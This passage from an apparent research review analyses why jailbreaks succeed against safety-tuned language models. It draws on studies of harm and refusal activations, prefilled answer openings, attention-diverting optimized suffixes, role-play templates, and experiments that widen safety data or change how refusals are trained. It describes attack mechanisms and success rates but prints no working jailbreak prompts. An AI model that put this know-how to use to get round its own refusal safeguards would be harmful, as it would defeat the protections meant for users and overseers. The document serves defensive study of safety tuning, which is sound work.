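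A missing harm signal is easier to interpret, but it isn't conclusive either. Rewording a request may actually make it less harmful, in which case a weak harm signal is accurate.

### An artificial task with known gaps

Jain and colleagues built an artificial task in which they controlled what the safety data covered. Each input combined an operation with material to perform it on, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. For example, folding a paper aeroplane might be forbidden, while folding a napkin or describing the history of paper aeroplanes would be allowed. The actual inputs were strings of symbols from a simple grammar, and each operation swapped symbols according to a fixed rule. A small model first learned to carry out the operations. Safety tuning then taught it to output a single "null" symbol, representing a stock refusal, for unsafe combinations.

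They compared three tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the null answer. Unlearning does the same and also penalizes the unsafe answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the null answer more likely, relative to the unsafe one, than it was before tuning.

Jain and colleagues based attacks on the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues had proposed. For competing objectives, one attack asked for a safe and an unsafe operation together, and another blended safe and unsafe kinds of material. For mismatched generalization, an attack used a symbol that never appeared in the safety data but meant the same as one that did, much like a request in a language that the safety data left out. Another attack added numerical vectors to the input and optimized them against the model.

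After tuning, the model's activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. To see where an attacked input fell, they compared its activation $\mathbf{a}$ with the average of each cluster:

$$\tau=\|\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}}\|-\|\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}\|.$$

A positive $\tau$ means the input lies closer to the safe average. Successful attacks moved unsafe inputs towards the safe cluster, and stronger attacks moved them further. Against one DPO model, the attack with blended material succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the attack with two operations.

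The attack with the unfamiliar symbol was designed as a case of missing coverage, so it shows what a coverage gap looks like inside a model. The blended material was meant to represent competing objectives, but it produced the same pattern. The safety data presumably contained few such blends, so this attack may have relied on a coverage gap too. Either way, the two causes can't be distinguished by how closely an attacked input resembles safe inputs.

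Another of their experiments suggests that coverage wasn't the only problem. They took the change that tuning had made to the model's weights, $\Delta W$, and applied it at different strengths:

$$W=W_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned model. When Jain and colleagues raised $\alpha$ above 1, the model from supervised fine-tuning became more resistant to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe inputs. They added no new prompts, so part of the original weakness was that tuning had not trained the model to refuse strongly enough. Tuning also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that tuning creates exploitable weaknesses, at least for attacks that make small changes.

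The same clusters appeared in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but the attack results above come from the artificial task. The study also analysed only successful attacks, and measured activations from the end of the input onwards. Activations for an attacked input may resemble those for a safe one there simply because the model is about to answer both.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this ambiguity in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by measuring activations at the end of the user's request and at the last of the few markers that separate the request from the model's reply. They did this in the tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

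Harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused were useful because they separate harmfulness from refusal. Requests grouped mostly by whether they were harmful at the end of the request, but by whether the model refused them at the last marker after it. A jailbreak that looks harmless at the last marker may therefore still have registered as harmful a few tokens earlier.

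They checked this by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction therefore affects whether the model classifies the request as harmful, and the refusal direction mostly affects whether it declines.

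For jailbreaks that succeeded, the table shows how often the activations at the end of the request were still closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

Suffixes left recognition of harm almost intact in all three models, so refusal must have failed at a later step. Persuasive rewording, which gives the model reasons to help, more often prevented recognition. Templates prevented it in nearly half of the successful cases on Qwen2 but in none on the Llama models, so the same kind of attack can work differently on different models. The method correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't simply label everything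 harmful.

The link can also fail without a jailbreak. Llama 2 answered some harmful requests that were asked plainly, 94% of which still lay on the harmful side. When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers between request and reply, Llama 3's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. Part of the link therefore seems to depend on the chat format, which models learn in tuning. Fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of compliance also made the models accept harmful requests, but barely changed how strongly the harm registered.

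### Attacks on the start of the answer

In some jailbreaks, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply so that the model continues as if it had already agreed to help. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this attack on four tuned open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The attack cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe trained to detect harm gave the harmful requests that the model now answered an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

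As Kwon acknowledges, the attack can't change the measured harm signal. A language model processes text from left to right, and the probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before any of the attacker's words, so those activations are identical with and without the attack. The measurement does show that the signal was strong before the attack, so weak recognition doesn't explain why the model complied.

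The probe responds to more than alarming words, since its average score was about 0.98 for harmful requests both with and without obvious trigger words. But its average was only 0.49 for unsafe prompts from a different collection, so the score depends partly on the wording of the request.

At full strength the attack works on nearly every prompt, which leaves too few refusals to test whether the harm score predicts them. Kwon therefore tried a weaker opening, which split 70 harmful prompts into 41 that the model refused and 29 that it answered. The harm score predicted this split with an AUC of 0.63 at one middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted the split about as well.

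With so few prompts, the standard error of the AUC is roughly 0.07, so the lower figure is only about two standard errors above chance. The higher figure comes from picking the best layer, which makes it look better than it would on new prompts. If the relationship is real, recognizing harm still pushes the model towards refusal, but a strong enough opening outweighs that push.

Kwon's experiments on base models provide more evidence about the cause. As a model writes its reply, it keeps drawing on the supplied opening through attention, the mechanism that carries information between parts of a text. Blocking this attention early in the reply raised the tuned model's refusal rate from 3% to 24%. As a control, blocking an equal amount of attention to other text gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the model's base version, blocking attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while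 the control left it at 64%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results.

The attack therefore relies largely on the model's tendency to continue text, which predates safety tuning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* had proposed much the same cause. In the comparison, Kwon treats the base model as having no refusal behaviour, which may not be quite true, since Kissane and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen base model often refused. The attack's effect on the base model is still good evidence that the tuned model inherited the weakness.

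Tuning is also responsible for how easily that habit overrides refusal. Kwon measured how the tuned model's activations differ between refusing and complying, then added that difference to the activations during the attack. Adding it early in the reply raised refusal to 74% on new requests, while a random change of the same size had no effect. In a separate experiment, adding only the harm direction restored 42% of refusals in the first half of the reply but 6% in the second. This supports the weak form, because refusal in this model depends heavily on the first few words, and a safeguard that could stop an answer later might have stopped the attack.

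Larger models were somewhat more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter tuned model refused 24% of requests under the attack, and a 14-billion-parameter model from another family refused 15%. Blocking attention to the opening did not clearly restore refusal in the 7-billion-parameter tuned model, so the details may differ in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Suffixes that draw attention away

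An optimized suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an automated search finds and attaches to the end of a request. Like a supplied opening, it leaves the request's wording unchanged, but it comes before the model starts to reply. Arditi and colleagues studied one on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how closely the activations just before the reply aligned with the refusal direction.

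For harmful requests, the activations lined up strongly with the refusal signal when there was no suffix or a random one. With the optimized suffix, they lined up about as little as they did for harmless requests. A random suffix is presumably just as unlike the safety data as an optimized one, but it left the refusal signal in place, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the attack.

They then examined the eight attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally focus on the harmful request. When the optimized suffix was added, the heads shifted their focus to it and mostly carried forward information about the suffix. The request therefore contributed less to refusal, even though its wording hadn't changed.

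This fits the weak form, with deliberate search finding the strings that exploit the mechanism. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that suffixes leave the harm signal almost intact. But Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix on one model, and didn't check whether the heads behaved the same way before safety tuning. If they did, the suffix may exploit a weakness in the model's attention that predates safety tuning.

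Other attacks may work in a similar way. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for attention heads that stop contributing to refusal under several kinds of attack, including optimized suffixes, many-shot prompts and requests rewritten by another language model. They found such heads mainly in the early layers of tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppressing eight of them, without any jailbreak prompt, raised the success rate of normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%.

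The experiment shows that suppressing these heads is enough to defeat refusal, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may work in other ways. They also found heads in the middle layers that kept responding to harm when attacks succeeded. This evidence is weaker because the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior under attack, so some were likely to end up in that group. The sample was also unusual. Of roughly 10,000 attacked prompts, only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 got an answer to a request the model refused when asked plainly.

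### Role play and its parts

Role-play jailbreaks use ordinary language and often leave the harmful request in plain view. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both inside the same role play. The average difference in activations between the paired requests shows how strongly the harm registers in the model.

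They compared this difference inside the role play, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, with the difference when they asked both requests plainly, $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\boldsymbol{\delta},\mathbf{r}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}.$$

A score near 1 means the original difference is still at full strength, and a score near 0 means little of it remains. When role play succeeded, the difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the start of the reply. It shrank more when role play had overturned a refusal than when the model still refused.

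Part of this result is again guaranteed, because instructions that come after the request can't change the activations at the request, for the same reason that a supplied opening can't. Only the text before the request could have weakened the difference there. The difference stayed strong despite that text, so the result still suggests that the model had detected the harm.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the change at the start of the reply affects behaviour. When they restored the part of the difference that role play had removed, the models refused more often, so the weakened signal is one cause of compliance.

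To find out which parts of the prompt weaken the signal, they tested every combination of a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions. A part that did little on its own could have a large effect when combined with others. As with other combined attacks, this could be because safety tuning did not cover the combination or because the combination conflicts more strongly with refusal.

### Whether attack families share a mechanism

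If all jailbreaks disabled refusal in the same way, a probe trained on some attacks should predict whether others will succeed. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods on five open models. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model responded.

When tested on the kinds of attack they were trained on, the probes were at least 70% accurate on every model and over 80% accurate on three. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt.

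The poor transfer may have a simpler cause. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures overall, but some methods succeed far more often than others. A probe could do well by learning to identify each method and how often it works, which wouldn't help with a method it wasn't trained on. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes may have missed a feature that all the attacks share.

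The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, which the paper describes as having no explicit safety fine-tuning. Probes for this model transferred consistently better to unfamiliar attacks than probes for the other models. This may mean that safety tuning creates a wider variety of weaknesses, which would support the weak form. But this was one model from a different developer, and attacks succeeded on it much more often, with a median success rate per method of 26%, compared with 2% to 10% for the others. Changing the activations the probes identified could also raise or lower the Mistral model's compliance with harmful requests, so some features that affect this compliance don't require safety tuning.

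*HARC* (2026) compares three attacks by measuring the harm and refusal signals separately. A persona template suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harm signal intact. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless prompts. When another language model rewrote the request, the harm signal disappeared but the refusal signal was active.

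The rewritten requests fit neither prediction of the recognition test, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. That signal therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses. Both signals became strong again during the replies to the persona and rewriting attacks, but too late to stop the answer, so attacks that start very differently can end the same way.

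### Which explanation fits each class of attack

The internal evidence points to different explanations for different attacks.

| Attack class | Does the harm register? | Explanation the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening of the answer | Yes, by construction | An inherited habit of continuing text, together with the weak form |
| Optimized suffix | Almost always | The weak form, with deliberate search |
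| Role play or persona template | Usually | The weak form, or missing coverage of the link to refusal |
| Persuasive rewording or rewriting | Often not | Missing coverage, unless the new wording makes the request milder |
| Disguise as code | Apparently not | Missing coverage |

The evidence on rewriting is the hardest to interpret. Nikolić and colleagues measured large losses of accuracy, which suggest that rewriting can change the question. For example, a request for instructions on folding a paper aeroplane could become a question about why paper aeroplanes fly. The model would be right to treat the new request as harmless, and its answer wouldn't help someone who wanted the folding instructions. Researchers need to check that a rewritten request still asks for the same harmful information before they count the model's answer as a failure to recognise harm.

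Measuring activations in a finished model can't show whether safety tuning built a fragile link or never trained the link to work in role play. Safety training a model on some kinds of role play and testing it on others would help distinguish the two.

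## Experiments that widen what the safety data covers

To test whether a jailbreak works because of missing examples, researchers can train two copies of a model identically, except for extra kinds of prompt in one copy's safety data, and then attack both. If missing coverage is the cause, the extra prompts should help mainly against attacks that resemble them.

### What to test besides the added prompts

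Suppose a developer adds play scripts about paper aeroplanes to the safety data, and the model then refuses such scripts. It may have learned to recognize a request for folding instructions in any setting. It may instead have memorized what these scripts look like, or it may now refuse every script, including one about a picnic. To tell these apart, the developer needs to test the model on harmless scripts and on a disguise that is still missing from the data, such as a letter.

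Let $F_D(g)$ be the share of harmful requests in style $g$ that a model answers after training on data $D$. If the developer adds style $A$ and leaves out style $B$, the share of the improvement that carries over is

$$\sigma=\frac{F_D(B)-F_{D+A}(B)}{F_D(A)-F_{D+A}(A)}.$$

If jailbreak success falls from 60% to 10% on scripts but only to 50% on letters, $\sigma$ is 10/50, or 0.2, which suggests that the model mostly memorized the scripts it was trained to refuse. A value near 1 suggests that it learned something general, but only if it still answers harmless requests in both styles.

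These experiments should also keep the amount of data the same, because extra examples can help even when they are of a familiar kind. In one run, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on half of a safety dataset answered 53.3% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, while a version trained on all of it answered 0.4%. Both were trained on the same mix of easy and hard examples. The same comparison on Llama 3 8B gave 6.0% and 5.4%, so the effect of adding data is hard to predict.

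### How far the test prompts lie from the training data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported those two runs in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and also measured the gap between their training and test prompts. They started with copies of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals other developers had removed. They used DPO, a preference method, to train each model on about 7,400 harmful prompts, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer. They then tested the models on three public sets of harmful requests.

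They measured the gap with a classifier two-sample test. An existing text encoder turned each prompt into a vector of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict from the vector whether the prompt came from the training set or a test set. They scored the classifier on prompts it had not seen. If the two sets are alike, its AUC is about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. The classifier distinguished the training prompts from each test set with an AUC of 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.998 for AdvBench, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training prompts.

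But the test doesn't show that the difference matters for refusal. The AdvBench prompts that the paper quotes are commands, and the training prompts it quotes are questions, so a classifier might tell them apart by grammar alone. The scores also don't predict where the models fail. AdvBench was the easiest set to distinguish from the training data, yet after ordinary DPO the Llama and Yi models gave fewer harmful answers on it than on the other two sets. Only Qwen3 did worst on AdvBench. A more useful measure would ignore differences in wording that don't affect whether a model refuses.

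Kumar and colleagues also sorted the prompts by type of harm, which shows the gaps in the training data more directly. Harms that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, the models answered 29.7% of requests about these harms and 16.5% of the rest. The table shows some of the categories, with results pooled over the three models. The last column gives results for a different training method that used the same data.

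| Harm | Share of training prompts | Answered after ordinary DPO | Answered after staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
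| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models failed roughly where the training data has gaps, as the missing-coverage explanation predicts, but two categories don't fit. Requests in the "other" category are common in the training data, yet the models answered about half of them, perhaps correctly, since many aren't clearly harmful. Requests about child sexual abuse are the rarest, yet the models answered none. So severity matters as well as coverage. Some of the thinly covered harms, such as unqualified advice, are also among the mildest, so a model may answer those requests because they seem less harmful rather than because it saw few examples.

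### Fewer failures from the same prompts

The staged method that Kumar and colleagues propose doesn't widen coverage at all. It changes the order of the examples and the way DPO measures progress. They first score each example by how the model responds before safety tuning:

$$m=\cos(\hat{y},y^{+})-\cos(\hat{y},y^{-}).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y^{+}$ the safe answer and $y^{-}$ the unsafe one, all represented as vectors. An example is easy if the model's answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and harder examples become available gradually within each stage. A quarter of the way through a stage, the easier half of its examples is available.

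DPO compares the model with a fixed reference copy, and its updates get smaller as the model favours safe answers more strongly than the copy does. The staged method replaces the copy with the latest model after each stage, which makes the updates larger again. It used the same total number of training steps as ordinary DPO for two of the models and slightly fewer for Yi.

The rate of harmful answers fell by about three quarters in both groups, from 29.7% to 7.5% on the thinly covered harms and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the others. The paper emphasizes that the gain was largest where coverage was thinnest, which is true only in percentage points. If the "other" category is left out, the paper's figures imply that the rate on the well-covered harms fell by more than four fifths, from about 13.8% to 2.3%. By that measure, the staged method helped most where the data was already good, and the thinly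 covered harms remained the weaker area.

For the question of what jailbreaks exploit, the size of the improvement matters more than where it was largest. The improvement came without new prompts, so gaps in the data can't have made most of the failures after ordinary DPO unavoidable. Jain and colleagues similarly made a model more resistant without new data by scaling up the weight change from tuning. The models' refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding requests stayed between 0% and 2%, so over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement, though their scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three points.

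Staged training also helped against an attack that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen3 8B, the attack succeeded 60.0% of the time after ordinary DPO and 23.5% after staged training. Kumar and colleagues also found that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of known unsafe answers, ordinary DPO made a typical token about 27 times less likely than before tuning, while staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. Since neither version had trained on supplied openings, this gain is hard to attribute to coverage. It fits the weak form of tuning-induced exploitability, in which the attack exploits how shallowly ordinary DPO had taught refusal.

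The same experiment comes close to the matched control needed to test the strong form. The starting models follow instructions and mostly don't refuse, and Kumar and colleagues added only safety training. Supplied openings worked on 82% to 89% of requests before the training and on 34% to 60% after ordinary DPO. Suffixes worked on 67% to 69% before and 16% to 32% after. Tuning therefore made these models safer under both attacks. However, the suffixes came from a search against other versions of the models, and a fresh search on each model might find more effective ones.

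Adding safety data can also make a model less safe if the data is poor. Kumar and colleagues found that in one popular safety dataset, 82% of the answers marked as better were themselves unsafe, because annotators had only chosen the less harmful of two bad answers. Such data covers a prompt but teaches the model the wrong response to it. When they trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO on a different dataset with noisier labels, it answered 72% of harmful test requests, compared with 22% after training on a cleaner dataset about a quarter of the size.

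### Adding attack styles

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) did change the prompts. They had a language model write harmful instructions in the voices of many invented characters, covering 14 areas of harm. They then disguised the instructions with six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, translation, personas and the past tense. Another model wrote safe answers.

To test attack styles, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the same kind of data. One had every instruction in the past tense. Another used ReNeLLM, a method that paraphrases requests, changes their structure and adds misspellings. The third mixed all six styles. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers scored five out of five for harm.

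| Test requests | No safety tuning | Past-tense data | Rewritten data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| JailbreakV, a jailbreak collection | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Training on past-tense requests greatly reduced failures on those requests but didn't help against personas. The $\sigma$ from past-tense requests to personas is about −0.2, or roughly zero if the small rise in persona failures is noise. The missing-coverage explanation predicts this result when a model learns surface cues. The fix reported in the 2024 paper on past-tense requests may therefore have been just as narrow.

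The other columns suggest that models can learn more than surface cues. Training on rewritten data, which contained no deliberate past-tense examples, gave nearly three quarters of the improvement on past-tense requests that training on past-tense data gave. Mixed data, in which only some examples were in the past tense, worked better on those requests than data written entirely in the past tense, which should have worked best if the model were only memorizing styles.

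Variety may not be the only reason the mixed data did so well. Wu and colleagues included a disguised instruction only if it had got past Llama 3.1 8B, so the examples were harder as well as more varied. They also tested past-tense requests and personas on different collections. The comparison lacks a version trained on the same instructions without any disguise, which would show how much of each improvement came from learning to refuse at all.

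Wu and colleagues also tested four existing datasets that had prompts but no answers. They wrote the answers with their own method and used 3,000 examples from each dataset. This comparison is cleaner because the answers had the same style and mainly the prompts differed. A model trained on AttaQ, which has fewer jailbreak styles, did about as well on HarmBench as one trained on the mixed data (1% against 2%). It did worse on past-tense requests (16% against 3%) and personas (19% against 9%). The pattern isn't perfect, since the AttaQ model did slightly better on StrongREJECT (7% against 9%).

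Narrowing the phrasing of the safety data also weakened protection. Training on undisguised instructions that a language model had reworded more simply left the highest harm rate on AdvBench at 27%, compared with 14% for the original wording and 31% without safety tuning. Narrowing the areas of harm had a similar but milder effect. A model trained on only two of the 14 areas did slightly better on those two, and worse on the rest, than one trained on all 14. It was still safer than the untuned model in every area, so some protection carries over to harms the data leaves out.

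The benefit of the mixed data also depended on the base model. On StrongREJECT, Gemma 7B had a rate of 18% with the mixed data and 49% with the strongest existing dataset. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 8% and 15%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the existing dataset did slightly better, at 7% compared with 9% for the mixed data. Because the pretraining run greatly affects which jailbreaks work, a coverage experiment on one base model is weak evidence about others.

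By 2025 the past-tense attack had become much less effective on some models. Wu and colleagues found that it raised the highest harm rate only from 0% to 5% on GPT-4o mini and from 1% to 8% on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It had no effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, which stayed at 19%, but it still raised the rate on Mistral 7B from 18% to 39%. Developers may have added past-tense prompts to their safety data, but broader training could have had the same effect.

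### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks after broad training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models on several attack styles and tested them on those styles and others. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, has the model summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that a disguise may hide the harm in a request, but the harm is easier to see in the answer. For example, if the policy banned instructions for folding paper aeroplanes, a request for a scene in which a character folds one might look innocent, but a summary listing the folds would clearly break the policy.

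Their 80,426 training examples include plain requests, prompts from a large public jailbreak collection (WildJailbreak), and prompts from three automated attacks. The table shows how often six attacks succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to an automated judge.

| Attack | In the added training data? | Original model | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (another model refines the request) | Yes | 74% | 30% | 59% |
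| PAP (persuasive rewording) | Yes | 35% | 3% | 91% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | Yes | 86% | 4% | 95% |
| TAP (a branching search for a wording that works) | No | 58% | 15% | 74% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a scenario) | No | 34% | 12% | 65% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | No | 48% | 1% | 99% |

The unfamiliar attacks were not clearly less successful than the familiar ones. PAIR remained the most successful attack even though the model had trained on thousands of PAIR prompts, because PAIR writes new prompts for each model it targets. When Cao and colleagues used PAIR prompts prepared against a different model, the success rate fell to 10%. An attack that deliberately searches for new prompts can therefore keep working after the model has trained on prompts in the same style.

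These results weaken the missing-coverage explanation less than they appear to, because an attack with a new name can still resemble the training prompts. TAP, like PAIR, searches for a wording that works on the target, and fictional settings are common in jailbreak collections. A two-sample test comparing each attack's prompts with the training set would help show how unfamiliar those prompts are.

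Cao and colleagues also removed the three automated attacks from the training data, leaving about 63,000 examples. Training on the full dataset gave stronger resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM, and they take this as evidence that a variety of attacks helps models generalize. That is plausible, but the full dataset was also about a quarter larger, which could explain some or all of the difference.

The smaller version still did better on several attacks than a model trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary answers, so more prompts of a similar kind didn't make up for a less effective form of answer. In another test, training on a random 500 of the 80,426 examples gave results comparable to training on the full set. This suggests that a few examples of each attack style may be enough when the model learns to examine its own answer. Coverage may still matter, because a random sample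 contains most of the attack styles.

The training also didn't make the model refuse more harmless requests. Across three tests of over-refusal, it answered 95.0% of harmless requests, up from 93.3% before training. This is probably because the training data contained more disguised harmless prompts (29,072) than disguised harmful ones (22,763), so the model couldn't do well by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. A competing defence, STAIR-DPO, resisted 82% of attacks on average but answered only 77% of the harmless requests.

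### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training pairs a plain request with a disguised version of it and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on several Google models. They collected harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in disguised form, then trained the model to respond to the disguised version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. This required only 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

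The design is a good test of coverage because the model itself writes the refusals, so their wording stays close to what it already used, and what changes is the range of prompts that lead to them. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column shows a variant that trains the activations at the end of the disguised prompt to match those for the plain one, instead of training the model to copy refusals.

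| Requests answered | Before | Trained on refusals | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Disguised harmful (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Disguised harmless (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on refusals almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of disguised harmless requests. It had apparently learned partly to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Similarly, Claude v1.3 refused harmless role play in Wei and colleagues' tests.

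One can ask whether the model became better at telling harmful from harmless requests or only more reluctant to answer. Let $b$ be the share of disguised harmless requests it answers and $h$ the share of disguised harmful ones. The ratio of the odds is

$$R=\frac{b/(1-b)}{h/(1-h)}.$$

If training only made the model more likely to refuse all requests, both odds would fall by a similar factor and $R$ would stay about the same. With the ClearHarm requests, $R$ rises from about 25 to 91, so the model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. With WildguardTest, $R$ falls from about 58 to 30. This fall is unreliable because the model refused only two of the 105 harmless requests before training, and three more refusals would have lowered the 58 to about 22. Still, the WildguardTest results show no sign that the model got better at recognizing harm.

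The increase in refusals of harmless requests varied between models. Gemma 3 27B went from answering 76.4% of the ClearHarm attacks to 11.0%, while its answers to disguised harmless requests fell only from 97.1% to 89.4%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they didn't add any for this purpose. They also tested jailbreaks from the training data together with new ones and didn't report the results separately, so the results can't show how much of the improvement carries over to new jailbreaks.

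Even if training on new prompts makes a model much more resistant to jailbreaks, that doesn't rule out a weakness made by safety tuning. The optimized suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. A developer could train a model on such suffixes until the attack stopped working, which is what we would expect if the safety data had not covered them. But before that training, the attack worked by interfering with the model's refusal mechanism, so the added examples would have repaired that mechanism, at least for suffixes of that kind.

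To separate the two, researchers can keep the prompts and change how the model learns from them, as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* does. It compares two ways of training on the same pairs of plain and disguised requests. In the supervised version, similar to the one Irpan and colleagues used, the model copies refusals that it produced before training began. In the on-policy version, the model responds to the disguised request as it currently would, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token $y_t$ of the response:

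$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{model}}(y_t\mid\text{disguised})-\log\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t\mid\text{plain}).$$

Training lowers this difference. Suppose the model begins to explain the first fold and gives the next word a probability of 50%, while the copy, which would have refused, gives it 1%. The difference is $\log 50$, or about 3.9, and the model learns to avoid that word. Training therefore corrects the model's own mistakes, including ones partway through an answer.

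The experiment used 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing. The attacker was a separate language model trained by reinforcement learning to defeat each defended model. The on-policy version resisted about 99% of the attacker's attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the supervised version. According to the abstract, it resisted 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, the attacker broke 87% of the test cases. The on-policy version did better in either case. The paper attributes the difference to the supervised version memorizing surface features of its training prompts. Both versions had the same pairs to learn from, so the supervised version's extra failures came from how it was trained, not from which requests the data left out.

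## Experiments that change how refusals are taught

The most direct way to test whether safety tuning creates weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit is to keep the training prompts fixed and change only the wording of the safe answers or the loss (the score that training tries to lower). If an attack then gets weaker, the old wording or loss was part of the reason it worked. The comparison of the two kinds of consistency training kept the prompts fixed in this way.

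Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model to refuse the same 80 questions about paper aeroplanes. One copy learns to open every refusal with the same apology, while the other learns 16 different openings. Both refuse plain questions equally often, but an attack gets folding instructions much more easily from the copy with a single opening. The questions can't explain this difference, because both copies were trained on the same ones. The result would support the weak form of tuning-induced exploitability, but not the strong form, since both copies might still be much safer than a model without safety tuning.

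The copies also need the same amount of training, because longer training may make a model refuse more firmly, however its refusals are worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two models trained similarly to OpenAI's o4-mini. They share an architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and the only intended difference is whether that safety training teaches refusals or safe completions. Most experiments on the form of refusals are smaller and less well controlled.

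### Why identical openings concentrate the training

Just before a model writes the first word of its reply, it scores every word it knows by comparing that word's vector, $\mathbf{w}_k$, with its current activation. If a training example asks for a refusal that begins with word $r$, training pushes the activation in the direction

$$\mathbf{w}_r-\sum_k p_k\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives to word $k$. The first term pulls towards the opening word of the refusal, and the second pushes away from whatever the model was about to write. When every refusal opens with the same word, the first term is identical for every example, which is why Labunets expects the pushes to line up.

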